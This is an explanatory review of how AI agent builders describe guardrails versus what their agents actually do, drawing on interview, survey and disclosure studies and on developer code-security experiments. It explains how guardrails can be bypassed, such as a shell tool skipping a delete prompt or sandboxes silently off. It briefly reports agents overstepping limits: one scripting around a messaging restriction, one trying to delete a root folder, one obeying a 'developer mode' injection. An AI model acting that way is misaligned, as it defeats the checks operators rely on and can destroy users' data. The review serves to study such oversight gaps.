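# Gaps between what AI agent builders report about safety and what their systems do

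## What counts as a gap between report and behaviour in an AI agent?

A gap between report and behaviour is a difference between how builders describe an AI agent's safety measures and what the software does when it runs. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run commands, and customer-service systems that look up a booking and issue a refund. Builders add safety measures because a mistaken action can delete data or move money. They describe these measures in interviews with researchers, survey answers, product documentation and compliance forms, and customers and regulators often have little other information to rely on.

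An agent builder is a person or company that turns a model into a working agent, whether or not they trained the model. Much of what a builder adds is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and decides which actions may go ahead. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching files or sending email. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 harnesses for coding agents and describes a loop they share. The harness gathers instructions, earlier messages and tool definitions for the model to read. The model proposes an action, the harness authorises and executes it, and the result goes back into the context for the next turn. Because the model only produces text and the harness carries out the actions, such as deleting a file, the harness is the natural place for a check that the model cannot skip.

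Agents can use tools that their builders did not write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, lets outside servers offer an agent tools along with written descriptions of them. Builders can also load skills, reusable packages of instructions and sometimes code for one kind of task. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model chooses among MCP tools using only their descriptions, because it cannot inspect the code while it plans. An inaccurate description can therefore mislead the agent as well as the people who rely on it.

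### The main kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any measure meant to prevent, limit or catch a harmful agent action. The easiest kind to add is a rule written into the prompt, which the builder relies on the model to follow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already flown, because the rule against it existed only in the prompt. On three sets of test tasks, agents broke rules of this kind in 20% to 78% of tasks. A better model helps. On one of the three sets, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards and current ones may do better still, but a prompt rule does not block an action if the model ignores it.

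Model-based checks add a second model that reads the agent's inputs or proposed actions and blocks whatever it judges unsafe. Hong and colleagues stress that these checks make bad actions rarer but do not rule them out. A few lines of ordinary code, by contrast, can compare a departure time with the clock and refuse the cancellation every time. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of agent products for *The Perils of Agency*, and one said of model-based checks that "you are introducing another point of failure".

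An approval prompt pauses the agent and asks a person to confirm. Permission rules specify in advance which tool calls may run freely, which need approval and which the harness must refuse. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces these rules, while prompt instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

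A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system confines a program to certain files and network addresses, whatever command the model has written. Network limits may be part of a sandbox or separate from it. They typically block outgoing connections except to an approved list, so that data cannot leave even if another check fails. Logs record what the agent did, but they don't stop anything by themselves and are useful only if somebody reads them.

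### Five meanings of "we have this guardrail"

A builder who says "we have this guardrail" may mean any of five things. Two terms help to separate them. A route is a path by which an agent can reach a given action, and an enforcement point is the place in the software where a guardrail allows or blocks that action.

| Statement | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The builder says the guardrail exists | A transcript, a survey answer, a page of documentation |
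| Present | The agent's code contains it | The source code |
| Switched on | It is active in the installation people use | The state of the running system |
| Complete | It covers every route to the action | A list of routes, each traced to an enforcement point |
| Effective | It stops the action in practice | A test that attempts the action and inspects the result |

Each statement can be true while the next is false. For instance, many guardrails are present but inactive. Zhu and colleagues rated ten mechanisms in each harness as always on, on by default, opt-in, absent or unknown, and about half of the mechanisms they could confirm were opt-in. The settings file doesn't always show whether a guardrail is running either. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic explains that if a user turns it on but the machine lacks a component it needs, the program runs commands unsandboxed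 unless the user has also set it to stop in that case. A builder could therefore truthfully report having enabled the sandbox and still be running without one. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, lists "the sandbox is on by default" as a common misunderstanding.

Completeness is harder to achieve for agents than for most software, because agents have so many ways of doing the same thing. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 offered several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might miss another. That figure counts projects exposed to the problem, not proven holes. According to the Claude Code documentation, its sandbox covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), but the agent's built-in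 file tools run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead. The University of Vermont warns its staff that both paths lead to the same files and that protecting one does not automatically protect the other. A permission rule can also block less than it appears to. A rule against the delete command "rm" matches the text of the command as the model usually writes it, so the same program started in a different form can still run. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

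A guardrail that covers every route can still fail. A model-based filter may misjudge an action, or a person may approve a prompt without reading it. Reading code will not show how often this happens. Dai and colleagues say that their own counts record whether a project contains a mechanism, not whether it works after deployment. To measure a mechanism's effect, Zhu and colleagues ran the same tasks with it on and off, then checked files, databases and network receivers for the result the attacker wanted. Even this kind of test covers only the routes the agent took during it.

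Security assessors drew similar distinctions long before agents existed. In the assessment step of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), assessors check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These criteria don't separately address whether a control covers every route to an action. For agents, that seems worth adding, since a check can work exactly as intended on one route and be missing from the others.

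### An agent that "asks before deleting anything"

Suppose a company sells an agent that keeps shared office folders in order, and its lead developer tells an interviewer that the agent "asks before deleting anything". The developer has reported a guardrail, and it is present in the code as a function that halts the delete-file tool, shows the user the file's name and waits for a yes. The guardrail is also switched on in every customer's installation.

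The agent also has a shell tool, which the developer added for compressing and converting files. When a user asks the agent to free some disk space, the model writes a command to delete a folder of old exports, and the harness passes it to the shell, which deletes the folder. No question appears on the screen, because the only enforcement point is inside the delete-file tool, which the command did not use. Nobody attacked the system, but the guardrail was incomplete and therefore also ineffective on this route.

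Adding a prompt to the shell tool would close that hole but would not make the developer's sentence true. The agent could overwrite a file with an empty one, which destroys the contents without deleting the file. It could write a script that removes files when someone runs it later. A storage service connected through MCP may have its own delete function. An auditor would have to list such routes and test each one. Even if every route led to a prompt, the guardrail could be complete but ineffective, because a user who has clicked yes forty times in a morning may well click yes on the next prompt too.

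Real products have settings that come close to this. When a Claude Code user turns on the sandbox in its "auto-allow" mode, shell commands that modify files inside the permitted folders run without a prompt, even if the user has chosen the mode in which the file-editing tools ask first. There are exceptions, such as delete commands that the program recognises as aimed at a critical path. Anthropic documents all this, so its account matches its software. But if a company built a product on Claude Code with these settings and told its customers that the agent asks before changing files, that claim would be false.

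The builder's wording matters. One of the IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that their agent asks for confirmation before actions such as "run the delete policy function". Because the developer named a function, a listener can at least ask what else can delete a policy, whereas the word "anything" would leave no room for that question.

### Kinds of mismatch

The folder company's developer overclaimed: the sentence promised more than the code delivers. Shi and colleagues sort mismatches between tool descriptions and code, and they illustrate them with a tool described as searching local files by name. If the description also promises a search of cloud storage that the code never performs, it overclaims. If the code quietly uploads the user's query to a remote server, the description has an omission. A description such as "process local files" is vague, since it would fit a search, a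 renaming or a deletion equally well. They keep a separate label for descriptions of the wrong task altogether, as when the "search" tool deletes the file. (Their formal definition covers any difference in function and any effect that the description leaves out.)

Vague safety claims deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they are hard to prove false. For example, almost any agent with an approval button satisfies the claim "We keep a human in the loop." That claim can't be tested until the builder says which actions need approval, who must give it and when.

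An account can also be out of date or deliberately false. These labels describe how a mismatch came about, so they can apply alongside the others. For example, the folder company might have written its documentation in January, when the agent had no shell tool, and added the tool in March. The documentation would have been accurate at first and become an overclaim in March. If the company had written the same text in April, knowing about the shell tool, it would have been lying. The text and the code are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires the version history or evidence of what the builder knew. Shi and colleagues count inconsistencies regardless of the author's intent, so their count does not measure the rate of dishonesty.

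A builder who does not mention a guardrail has not claimed to lack it, so silence needs separate treatment. Only seven of the 35 developers in the IBM interviews described approval steps or similar limits on their agents' autonomy. The other 28 agents may also have had such limits, because the interviewers asked each person to map the controls for a single risk, in a session of about an hour, and did not try to collect a full inventory. Zhu and colleagues are similarly cautious in their ratings. They mark a mechanism "absent" only when they have positive evidence that the harness lacks it, and "unknown" when the evidence is missing or contradictory, as it was for 112 of their 400 ratings.

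An omission misleads when the audience has reason to treat an account as complete. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about and sends the query to an analytics service. The tool's description mentions only the weather, so the user and the model both treat the tool as a simple lookup, and the omission misleads them much as a false statement would.

### Why builders' accounts are still needed

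Since reports can diverge from software in all these ways, a researcher might prefer to read the code instead. Studies of ordinary computer users lend this some support. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,092 survey responses about software updates with records from 517,932 machines. People said they would install an update within a week, but most users in the records took a few weeks. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) followed 122 people for six weeks and found that self-reports matched measured behaviour for relatively few habits, mostly ones that call for a specific, regular action. Neither study looked at developers, who know far more about their own systems. But if the pattern carries over at all, a builder might well misremember a setting that somebody chose once, months ago.

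Redmiles and colleagues note, however, that field data give little evidence of why people act as they do, and the same is true of source code. If a repository has no sandbox, the code doesn't show whether the team never thought of one, judged it too expensive or planned it for the next release. In the IBM interviews, developers gave reasons. Twenty-two of the 35 said that safety measures raised engineering costs, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another explained that a team with few engineers had "prioritized other functionalities first". These answers are also reports, with the usual weaknesses, and they come from one company and from people who had already worked on agent risks. But scanning the code would not have revealed these reasons, and anyone who wants builders to add guardrails needs to know what stops them. NIST accordingly lists interviews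 as one of three assessment methods, alongside examining documents and systems and testing them.

What counts as a failure also partly depends on what the builder intended. In the folder example, the developer may have left out the prompt on the shell route by mistake. They may equally have left it out on purpose, because they regarded old exports as disposable and wanted prompts only for original documents. The code would look the same either way, but the company would need to fix the code if the omission was a mistake and correct its report if it was deliberate.

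## What do agent builders say about their guardrails, and what do they leave out?

Builders describe their guardrails in confidential interviews and surveys, and in the documents their companies publish. Lee and colleagues conducted the most detailed interviews, with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. The developers' agents worked most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services.

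### What IBM's developers said they had built

Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various agent risks were to their product. The developer then ranked five of the relevant risks, which the researchers picked at random, and explained the order. Most of the reasons concerned the product's success. Fourteen developers ranked a risk highly because it would make the agent do its task badly, 13 because it would put users off, 12 because a failure in live use would be severe, and 11 because it could bring legal or financial penalties. Developers ranked risks lower when they trusted the technology. One worried less about the agent inventing tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". The researchers had no way to check that belief, though it affected how much attention the risk received.

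For the second exercise, each developer drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the centre. On one side they listed possible causes, such as a failing tool, and the controls meant to prevent them. On the other they listed consequences, such as a security incident, and the controls meant to limit the damage. This exercise is more demanding than asking developers whether they have guardrails, because they have to tie each control to a particular cause or consequence. But the diagram doesn't show where in the software a control sits or which routes it covers.

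| Control | Developers who described it (of 35) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing steps or outputs in advance | 15 | A "predefined workflow" replaces free planning |
| Action validation | 14 | A second agent checks that an explanation fits the recommended steps |
| Making behaviour visible to users | 13 | The agent cites the sources it used |
| Data-flow sanitisation | 11 | Dummy data replaces personal information |
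| Access control | 9 | The agent never combines a confidential sales database with Google Search |
| Narrowing the choice of tools | 8 | Each tool has one specific purpose |
| Human approval | 7 | A user can revise a customer-support plan |
| Narrowing the agent's goals | 5 | The team gives the agent easier problems |
| Timeouts | 3 | The agent stops after too many rounds |

A developer could name several controls, so the counts overlap. Because each diagram covered only one risk, the counts don't show how common a control is across IBM's products.

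The list shows which protections came to mind for developers, and much of it consists of models checking other models. Lee and colleagues report no category for sandboxes, although some of the access controls may have served part of the same purpose. Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because a language model ran them. Rules written into prompts raised the same concern, and one developer said that such constraints "are not really constraints".

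Many developers had little way to tell how well their controls worked. Ten struggled to assess risks at all, for example because nobody could say what the correct answer to a legal or compliance task would be. Thirteen said that mature controls did not yet exist. A developer in this position can report having a validator, but any claim about how well it works is closer to a guess.

Fifteen developers also described limited ownership of risks that arose in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their own job. One worked on a system that combined parts built by different teams. Another depended on a tool with a known vulnerability that the team owning the tool did not prioritize. A developer asked about "the agent's guardrails" may therefore answer honestly but describe only the part they know.

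The study covers a single company, which had an internal AI ethics board and its own governance software. Lee and colleagues recruited participants for their experience with agent risks. They warn that these participants were probably more aware of risk than most developers, and that the findings shouldn't be generalized to the whole industry. The three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees at the time, though authors from outside IBM helped develop the themes. A sample like this seems more likely to overstate than understate how careful agent builders are in general.

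### What independent developers notice and miss

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 Chinese developers with much less support, who build and publish agents alone or in small teams outside any company. Most had responded to recruitment posts on the social platforms Rednote and WeChat. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviews averaged about 40 minutes and covered the specific agents each person had built.

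When the interviewers asked about security and privacy, these developers talked mostly about bad answers. They worried about invented facts, copyright and unsuitable content, such as a children's agent explaining how to make a bomb. Without being asked, only one raised prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects an agent by placing instructions in text it will read. Eleven were unaware of certain other attacks, such as reverse-engineering a model, even after the interviewers mentioned them. Eight did recognise that people might manipulate an agent through its input. One of them had seen a viewer type "developer mode" into a live chat and tell a digital presenter to meow 100 times, which it did.

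Agent builders' privacy protections were often only promises. One developer told users that the team could technically read their data, but promised to avoid doing so whenever possible. Users generally accepted this. Such a promise may be sincere, but nothing in the software stops the developer from reading the data.

Thirteen of the 28 participants admitted that they sent user data to outside services or stored it without encryption, which are quite different practices. The true number may well be higher, because any agent that calls a hosted model sends its users' words to another company, as one participant pointed out. A researcher could also mistake a stated standard for a description of the product, as when one participant called encryption "nearly a must."

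What builders say about safety also depends on what other companies say. Twenty-one of the developers rarely read formal documents such as privacy policies before building on a service. Six said they had not added protections on their own servers because they assumed reputable services were secure by default. If one of these developers told a customer that the data was safe, the customer would be relying on a supplier's statement that the developer had probably never read.

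The IBM developers noticed more outside threats than the independent developers did. Ten of the 35 worried about attacks on, or damage to, the resources their agents could reach, and 14 worried about leaks of personal or proprietary information. The method may explain some of this difference, since the IBM developers had rated a list of risks beforehand, while the independent developers had to think of risks themselves. But the IBM developers also had colleagues checking their work, including cybersecurity staff, whom independent developers don't have. In one case, those staff flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the top-level folder that contains everything else on the machine.

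The two groups had more in common on responsibility and priorities. Ten of the independent developers passed some responsibility to the platform or to users, much as IBM's developers pointed to other teams. Nine put off security and privacy work until their product grew or faced a concrete threat. Both groups also made agents safer by limiting their autonomy, and ten of the independent developers replaced open-ended planning with fixed workflows. This measure, at least, is fairly easy to verify, because a fixed workflow should be visible in the code.

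Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more engaged than other developers, and that people may misremember or present themselves favourably. They asked for specific examples to keep answers close to experience, but they did not inspect the agents.

### What larger surveys add

Two further studies surveyed builders, and each gives a figure that a reader could easily mistake for a measurement of guardrails. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering and a survey of 80 more. Of those who rated the practice, 80.8% considered it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, through sandboxes, minimal access rights, interception of tool calls or human authorisation. This figure records opinions, and a respondent who rated these limits effective could still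 ship an agent without them. The interviews suggest why. Participants said that teams sometimes resisted safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they recognised the danger, and one said, "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

The other figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which combined 20 case studies with survey answers about 86 agents in live or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. We can't tell from this answer whether the harness forces a stop or the task is usually over by then, and only a forced stop would restrain an agent that went wrong and kept going. The data date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They also found that 75% of teams used no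 formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. Many builders' confidence in their agents thus comes from people looking at outputs, which is a reasonable way to judge quality but a poor way to find failures that haven't happened yet.

Approval prompts depend on the person using the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents rather than build them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than the rest. These answers are also self-reported, but people have little motive to say they were careless when they weren't.

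AI-generated answers are also a new source of error in online surveys of this kind. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and some that identified themselves as bots. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

### Builders who admit that their controls are weak

Some builders admit their guardrails' weaknesses. One IBM developer who had used a disclaimer as a control called it "a crappy solution". Another said that the team's validator agent had too little training in its subject and couldn't always judge what it was checking. Six of the 35 acknowledged that their controls reduced a risk without removing it. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described failures in some detail, including an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way round a restriction on broadcasting messages. The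 independent developers volunteered facts about their data handling that might have alarmed a customer.

A researcher who discounted every builder's claims by the same amount would therefore treat many of these people unfairly. But the participants spoke under a promise of anonymity, and to researchers rather than customers. The phrase "crappy solution" seems unlikely to appear in product documentation, so frankness in interviews is weak evidence that published claims are equally frank.

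Builders can also only admit to weaknesses they know about. The developer in the folder example might have agreed that users click through prompts too quickly and still not have known that the shell tool bypassed the prompt. A builder can doubt guardrails in general and still be confidently wrong about a specific one. In the IBM interviews, the group that doubted its validators also included the developer who said their agents no longer hallucinated.

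### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the broadest source on builders' public statements. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, the web browser Perplexity Comet and Microsoft's tools for building business agents. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, on subjects ranging from price and legal documents to approval rules and sandboxing. Each researcher handled particular fields across all the agents, and at least one other person checked every entry. The researchers used public material such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. They sometimes opened accounts to look at a product's interface, but they did not test how the agents behaved.

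The coding rules distinguish "None found," which means the researchers found no public information, from "None," which means they confirmed the feature was absent. Press coverage of such projects can easily blur the two, and a reader who sees that an agent has "no sandboxing information" may conclude that it has no sandbox.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%. Eight fields for each agent concern safety and evaluation, and 135 of those 240 (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of the remaining fields. The share of empty safety fields was 66% for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Small differences between these groups deserve little weight, because the counts changed between two versions of the Index that describe the same products on the same date, 31 December 2025. When the University of Cambridge announced the Index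 in February 2026, in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the total was 198 blanks and browser agents had the worst record.

Test results were especially scarce. For 25 of the 30 agents, the companies disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had their own system card, a formal document on the agent's safety and evaluation: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only these four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. For other agents, companies relied on documents about the underlying model. Even an accurate model report can leave out the harness, which is where the folder company's missing prompt would have been.

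The entries on guardrails are similarly thin. The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine agents, and a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine. Seven of the 13 business products described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing or other containment. The company providing the platform can truthfully say that approval is available, but only the customer knows whether anyone turned it on. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically in response to an event can run without it. PacketLabs carried out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues could find neither the method nor the results.

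The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% replied, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Most entries therefore reflect what outsiders could find, without a useful check by the companies. The AI Agent Index website still presents the 2025 edition as current, and no later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some of the products will have changed a good deal since the entries were written.

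### Silence is different from a false claim

The Index measures non-disclosure, which means that a company has published nothing about a guardrail. It does not measure the gap between what companies report and what their agents do. Publishing something untrue about a guardrail is misreporting, and either problem can occur whether or not the product is otherwise safe.

| | The guardrail works | The guardrail is missing or fails |
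|---|---|---|
| **The company describes it as working** | Accurate disclosure | Misreporting |
| **The company does not mention it** | Undisclosed protection | Undisclosed weakness |

The Index can place a product in a row of this table, but choosing the column takes code, configuration or a test. So the fact that 56% of the safety fields are blank doesn't mean that 56% of guardrails are missing, let alone that companies misdescribe that many.

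When safety information is missing, the company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or may not want to show attackers how its filters work. It may also have published the information in a language that the researchers did not search. Most of the five agents from Chinese companies lacked documented safety frameworks, but Staufer and colleagues say that compliance may exist without public documents. An agent with no recorded security incidents may not have had any.

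Even a product with information in every safety field may not have every protection turned on. Claude Code was the most open of the 30 products on this measure, as the only one with information in all eight fields. But an entry under "sandboxing" records only that the documentation describes a sandbox, and Claude Code's is off by default.

Companies that disclose more also give others more chances to find errors. Suppose one company publishes forty specific claims about its guardrails, two of which are false, while a competitor publishes none. Only the first has misreported, though the second may well have the worse product. A fair comparison would count false claims as a share of the claims made and separately report what each company doesn't disclose. A regulator who punished only false statements would give companies a reason to say less.

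Non-disclosure is still a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent, because buyers can't check claims that companies haven't made. Requiring companies to publish more would address this, but somebody would still have to test whether the new statements were true.

### No study has compared builders' accounts with their own agents

The interviews and surveys record what builders believe or are willing to say, and the Index records what companies publish. None of them tests an agent's behaviour. A search up to early December 2026 found no study that interviewed builders about their systems and then audited those systems.

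The closest attempt at an outside check covers software built on pre-trained models in general. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 and compared the concerns they raised with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They concluded that developers were generally well aware of safety concerns but often did too little about them, particularly when preparing a project and choosing a model. The incident reports could show dangers that developers as a group overlook, but not whether any participant had described their own software correctly, because the reports weren't based on checks of the participants' systems.

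Pan and colleagues call direct auditing of deployed agents a complementary approach and say they are pursuing it as follow-up work. The IBM study would also have been a good starting point for an audit, because its 35 diagrams attach named controls to specific causes and consequences. An auditor with access to the code could have looked for each control and then tried to bypass it.

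## How often are developers wrong about the security of code they wrote?

Researchers have studied this for ordinary software by asking developers whether their code was secure and then inspecting it. In an experiment with 256 Python programmers, about one in five working solutions was insecure even though its programmer believed it was secure. In a smaller study, developers wrongly called 15% of all solutions secure, which was 43% of the solutions they called secure. These figures show that competent people can be wrong about their own work, but they don't carry over directly to guardrails because the tasks were small and none involved agents.

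### A test of five cryptography libraries

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, tested five Python libraries (packages of ready-made code) for encrypting data. They emailed programmers who had contributed to Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave each volunteer one library at random. Some volunteers had to create and store an encryption key, and to encrypt and decrypt a text. Others did the equivalent tasks with separate public and private keys, and also had to check a digital certificate, which proves a server's identity. The instructions made it clear that security mattered by describing an app for people who gather evidence in dangerous places and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

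Two reviewers assessed each solution independently, and a third settled disagreements. They first checked whether the code worked. If it did, they went through a list of security choices, such as key length, the encryption method and whether the program stored the key in encrypted form. They rated a solution insecure if any of these choices was bad.

Participants then saw their own code again and rated how strongly they agreed that it was secure on a five-point scale. For 78 of the 396 working solutions (19.7%), the participant agreed or strongly agreed, but the reviewers had judged the code insecure.

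This 20% is a share of working solutions, not of developers. A customer who hears a developer call code secure would want to know the chance that the developer is mistaken. That chance must be higher than 20%, because participants did not call all 396 solutions secure.

The survey left "secure" undefined because the researchers wanted to know whether people were satisfied with their code in general. Some of the 78 errors may therefore reflect a lower standard rather than a false belief about what the code did. On the other hand, the reviewers could only mark down problems on their list, so they may have missed other errors. The volunteers were more active on GitHub than the average person invited, though about three-quarters had no security background.

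Acar and colleagues looked for factors that would predict when developers were wrong about the security of their code and found none that reached statistical significance. Neither the library they used nor a background in security made a clear difference. At least in a sample of this size, a customer could not have identified the developers who judged their own code reliably by asking about their training.

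### Password storage, with and without a request for security

A website should never store passwords as users type them. It should run each one through a hash function, which produces a string that nobody can practically turn back into the password. It should also add a random "salt" to each password, so that two users with the same password get different strings, and choose a slow hash function, so that a thief can't test billions of guesses a second.

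Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to finish a social network's registration feature. They asked half to store passwords securely and told the other half the study was about the usability of programming frameworks. They scored each solution out of seven and treated six as industry best practice.

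None of the ten students in the second group protected the passwords. Of the ten who received the request, seven added some protection and four reached a score of six. Sixteen of the 20 solutions fell short, but most of the students who wrote them knew it when an interviewer asked.

| | Code scored six or more | Code scored below six |
|---|---|---|
| **Student thought the storage was secure** | 4 | 3 |
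| **Student thought it was not secure** | 0 | 13 |

Three of the 20 students (15%) wrongly thought their storage was secure. Only seven students thought theirs was secure, so 43% of that group were wrong. One of the three scored 5.5 points, just short of the standard, and a more lenient examiner would have counted only two errors. The numbers are too small for either percentage to be a good estimate for developers in general. Still, the rate of insecure code alone would have been a poor guide to how often the students misjudged their code's security.

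The students probably answered more accurately because they had just completed a survey that mentioned password storage. One student noticed the missing protection only while filling in the survey. If a manager had asked an hour earlier whether the registration feature was ready, that student might well have said yes.

The researchers later extended the experiment to 40 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that only two of the 20 students who weren't asked for security attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who were. Of the 28 students who added no working protection, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer.

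To test that explanation, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to write similar code, initially offering €100 or €200, and revealed the real purpose only after the freelancers had finished. The freelancers' solutions were about as good as the students', and the higher fee had no detectable effect on security. Several freelancers said afterwards that they would store passwords securely without being told, but their own first submissions had been insecure. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore warn against relying on what developers report about secure storage.

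Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*, adds a group of developers employed by companies. They did better than the students and freelancers, but explicitly asking for security still made a significant difference.

### Developers working with AI assistants

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password experiment in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* because AI assistants had changed how developers write this kind of code. Their main sample was 80 freelancers, who did the work between February and June 2024 with tools that are now old. The researchers randomly assigned them to four equal groups. One received no extra instructions, one had to use an AI tool, one had to store passwords securely, and one had to do both.

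Of the 40 freelancers who were not asked for security, 32 first submitted code that left the passwords unprotected, compared with nine of the 40 who were asked. The researchers then asked all 41 for secure storage, and 35 sent a revision. Nineteen of the revisions scored at least six out of seven, and the other 16 scored lower despite the direct request.

Most of the six who sent no revision believed the passwords were already safe. Three said the passwords were "encrypted", but their code only converted them to Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that anyone can easily reverse. A fourth thought Base64 was secure, and a fifth thought the database had encrypted the passwords. On average, the 80 freelancers rated their knowledge of secure password storage at 5.3 out of 7.

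In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) measured developers' confidence and the security of their code in the same experiment. They hired 159 developers to build login and link-saving features for a small website. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. All the developers knew security was part of the task. Reviewers gave one point for storing passwords securely and one for each of four common weaknesses the code avoided.

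| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own security rating (apparently out of 7) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Reviewers' security score (out of 5) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Developers in every group rated their code fairly highly, though it failed most of the checks. But the ratings and the security scores measure different things, and the published averages don't pair each developer's rating with that developer's score. The averages suggest overconfidence but don't show what share of the developers were wrong. Security scores did not differ statistically significantly between the three groups, and developers with more programming experience tended to write somewhat better code.

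Gemini has improved a great deal since the versions that Jost and colleagues tested, and a current model may well protect passwords without a reminder. More developers' claims about security would then be true, but the developers would be no better at judging them. In the experiment, Gemini users had fewer problems with passwords, but their code was as vulnerable to forged requests as everyone else's, and they were about as confident as the other participants.

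Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about their security habits, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026). The tasks contained security problems that the instructions did not mention. At least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first prompt, including people who had just described the relevant dangers. Only two caught a problem that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the generated code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained.

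Several developers in that study said they treated AI as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, but they did not consistently ask it for secure code during the session. The sample is small, and the interviews may have made people think about security more than usual. Still, of these studies, this one is the closest to a researcher interviewing an agent builder, because it compared what developers said about their working habits with what they did.

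Earlier experiments with assistants gave mixed results. Perry and colleagues found that people using a 2022 OpenAI model wrote less secure code than people without it and were more likely to think their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with a similar model introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. Because those models are old, neither result is much evidence about assistants in late 2026.

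### Why developers misjudge their own code

Some developers don't know what "secure" requires for the task. One student in the first password study said that "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure". MD5 is an old hash function that attackers can compute extremely fast, and the student had not added a salt. Several freelancers in the 2019 study seem to have accepted Base64 because the result looked scrambled. In the Gemini experiment, about 95% of solutions were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Only four participants mentioned defending against it. Developers who have never heard of an attack can't consider it when rating their code, and the independent agent developers who did not think of prompt injection couldn't consider it either.

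Developers also get much better feedback about whether code works than about whether it is safe. A program that accepts any server certificate without checking it will still connect to every genuine server, so its developer will see nothing wrong until somebody presents a fake. Certificate checking was the hardest task in the cryptography experiment. Only 22% of the participants who attempted it produced working code, and none of that code was secure.

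Few developers look for other feedback. Hazhirpasand, Nierstrasz and Ghafari (2021), in *Worrisome Patterns in Developers*, surveyed 97 people who had used cryptography in open-source projects. Four in five called themselves knowledgeable or very knowledgeable about cryptography, but only 18 of the 97 used an automated tool to check such code. Just over half relied on reading it themselves. The researchers had found these people through an earlier study of their code, but the survey was anonymous, so they could not compare the answers with the code.

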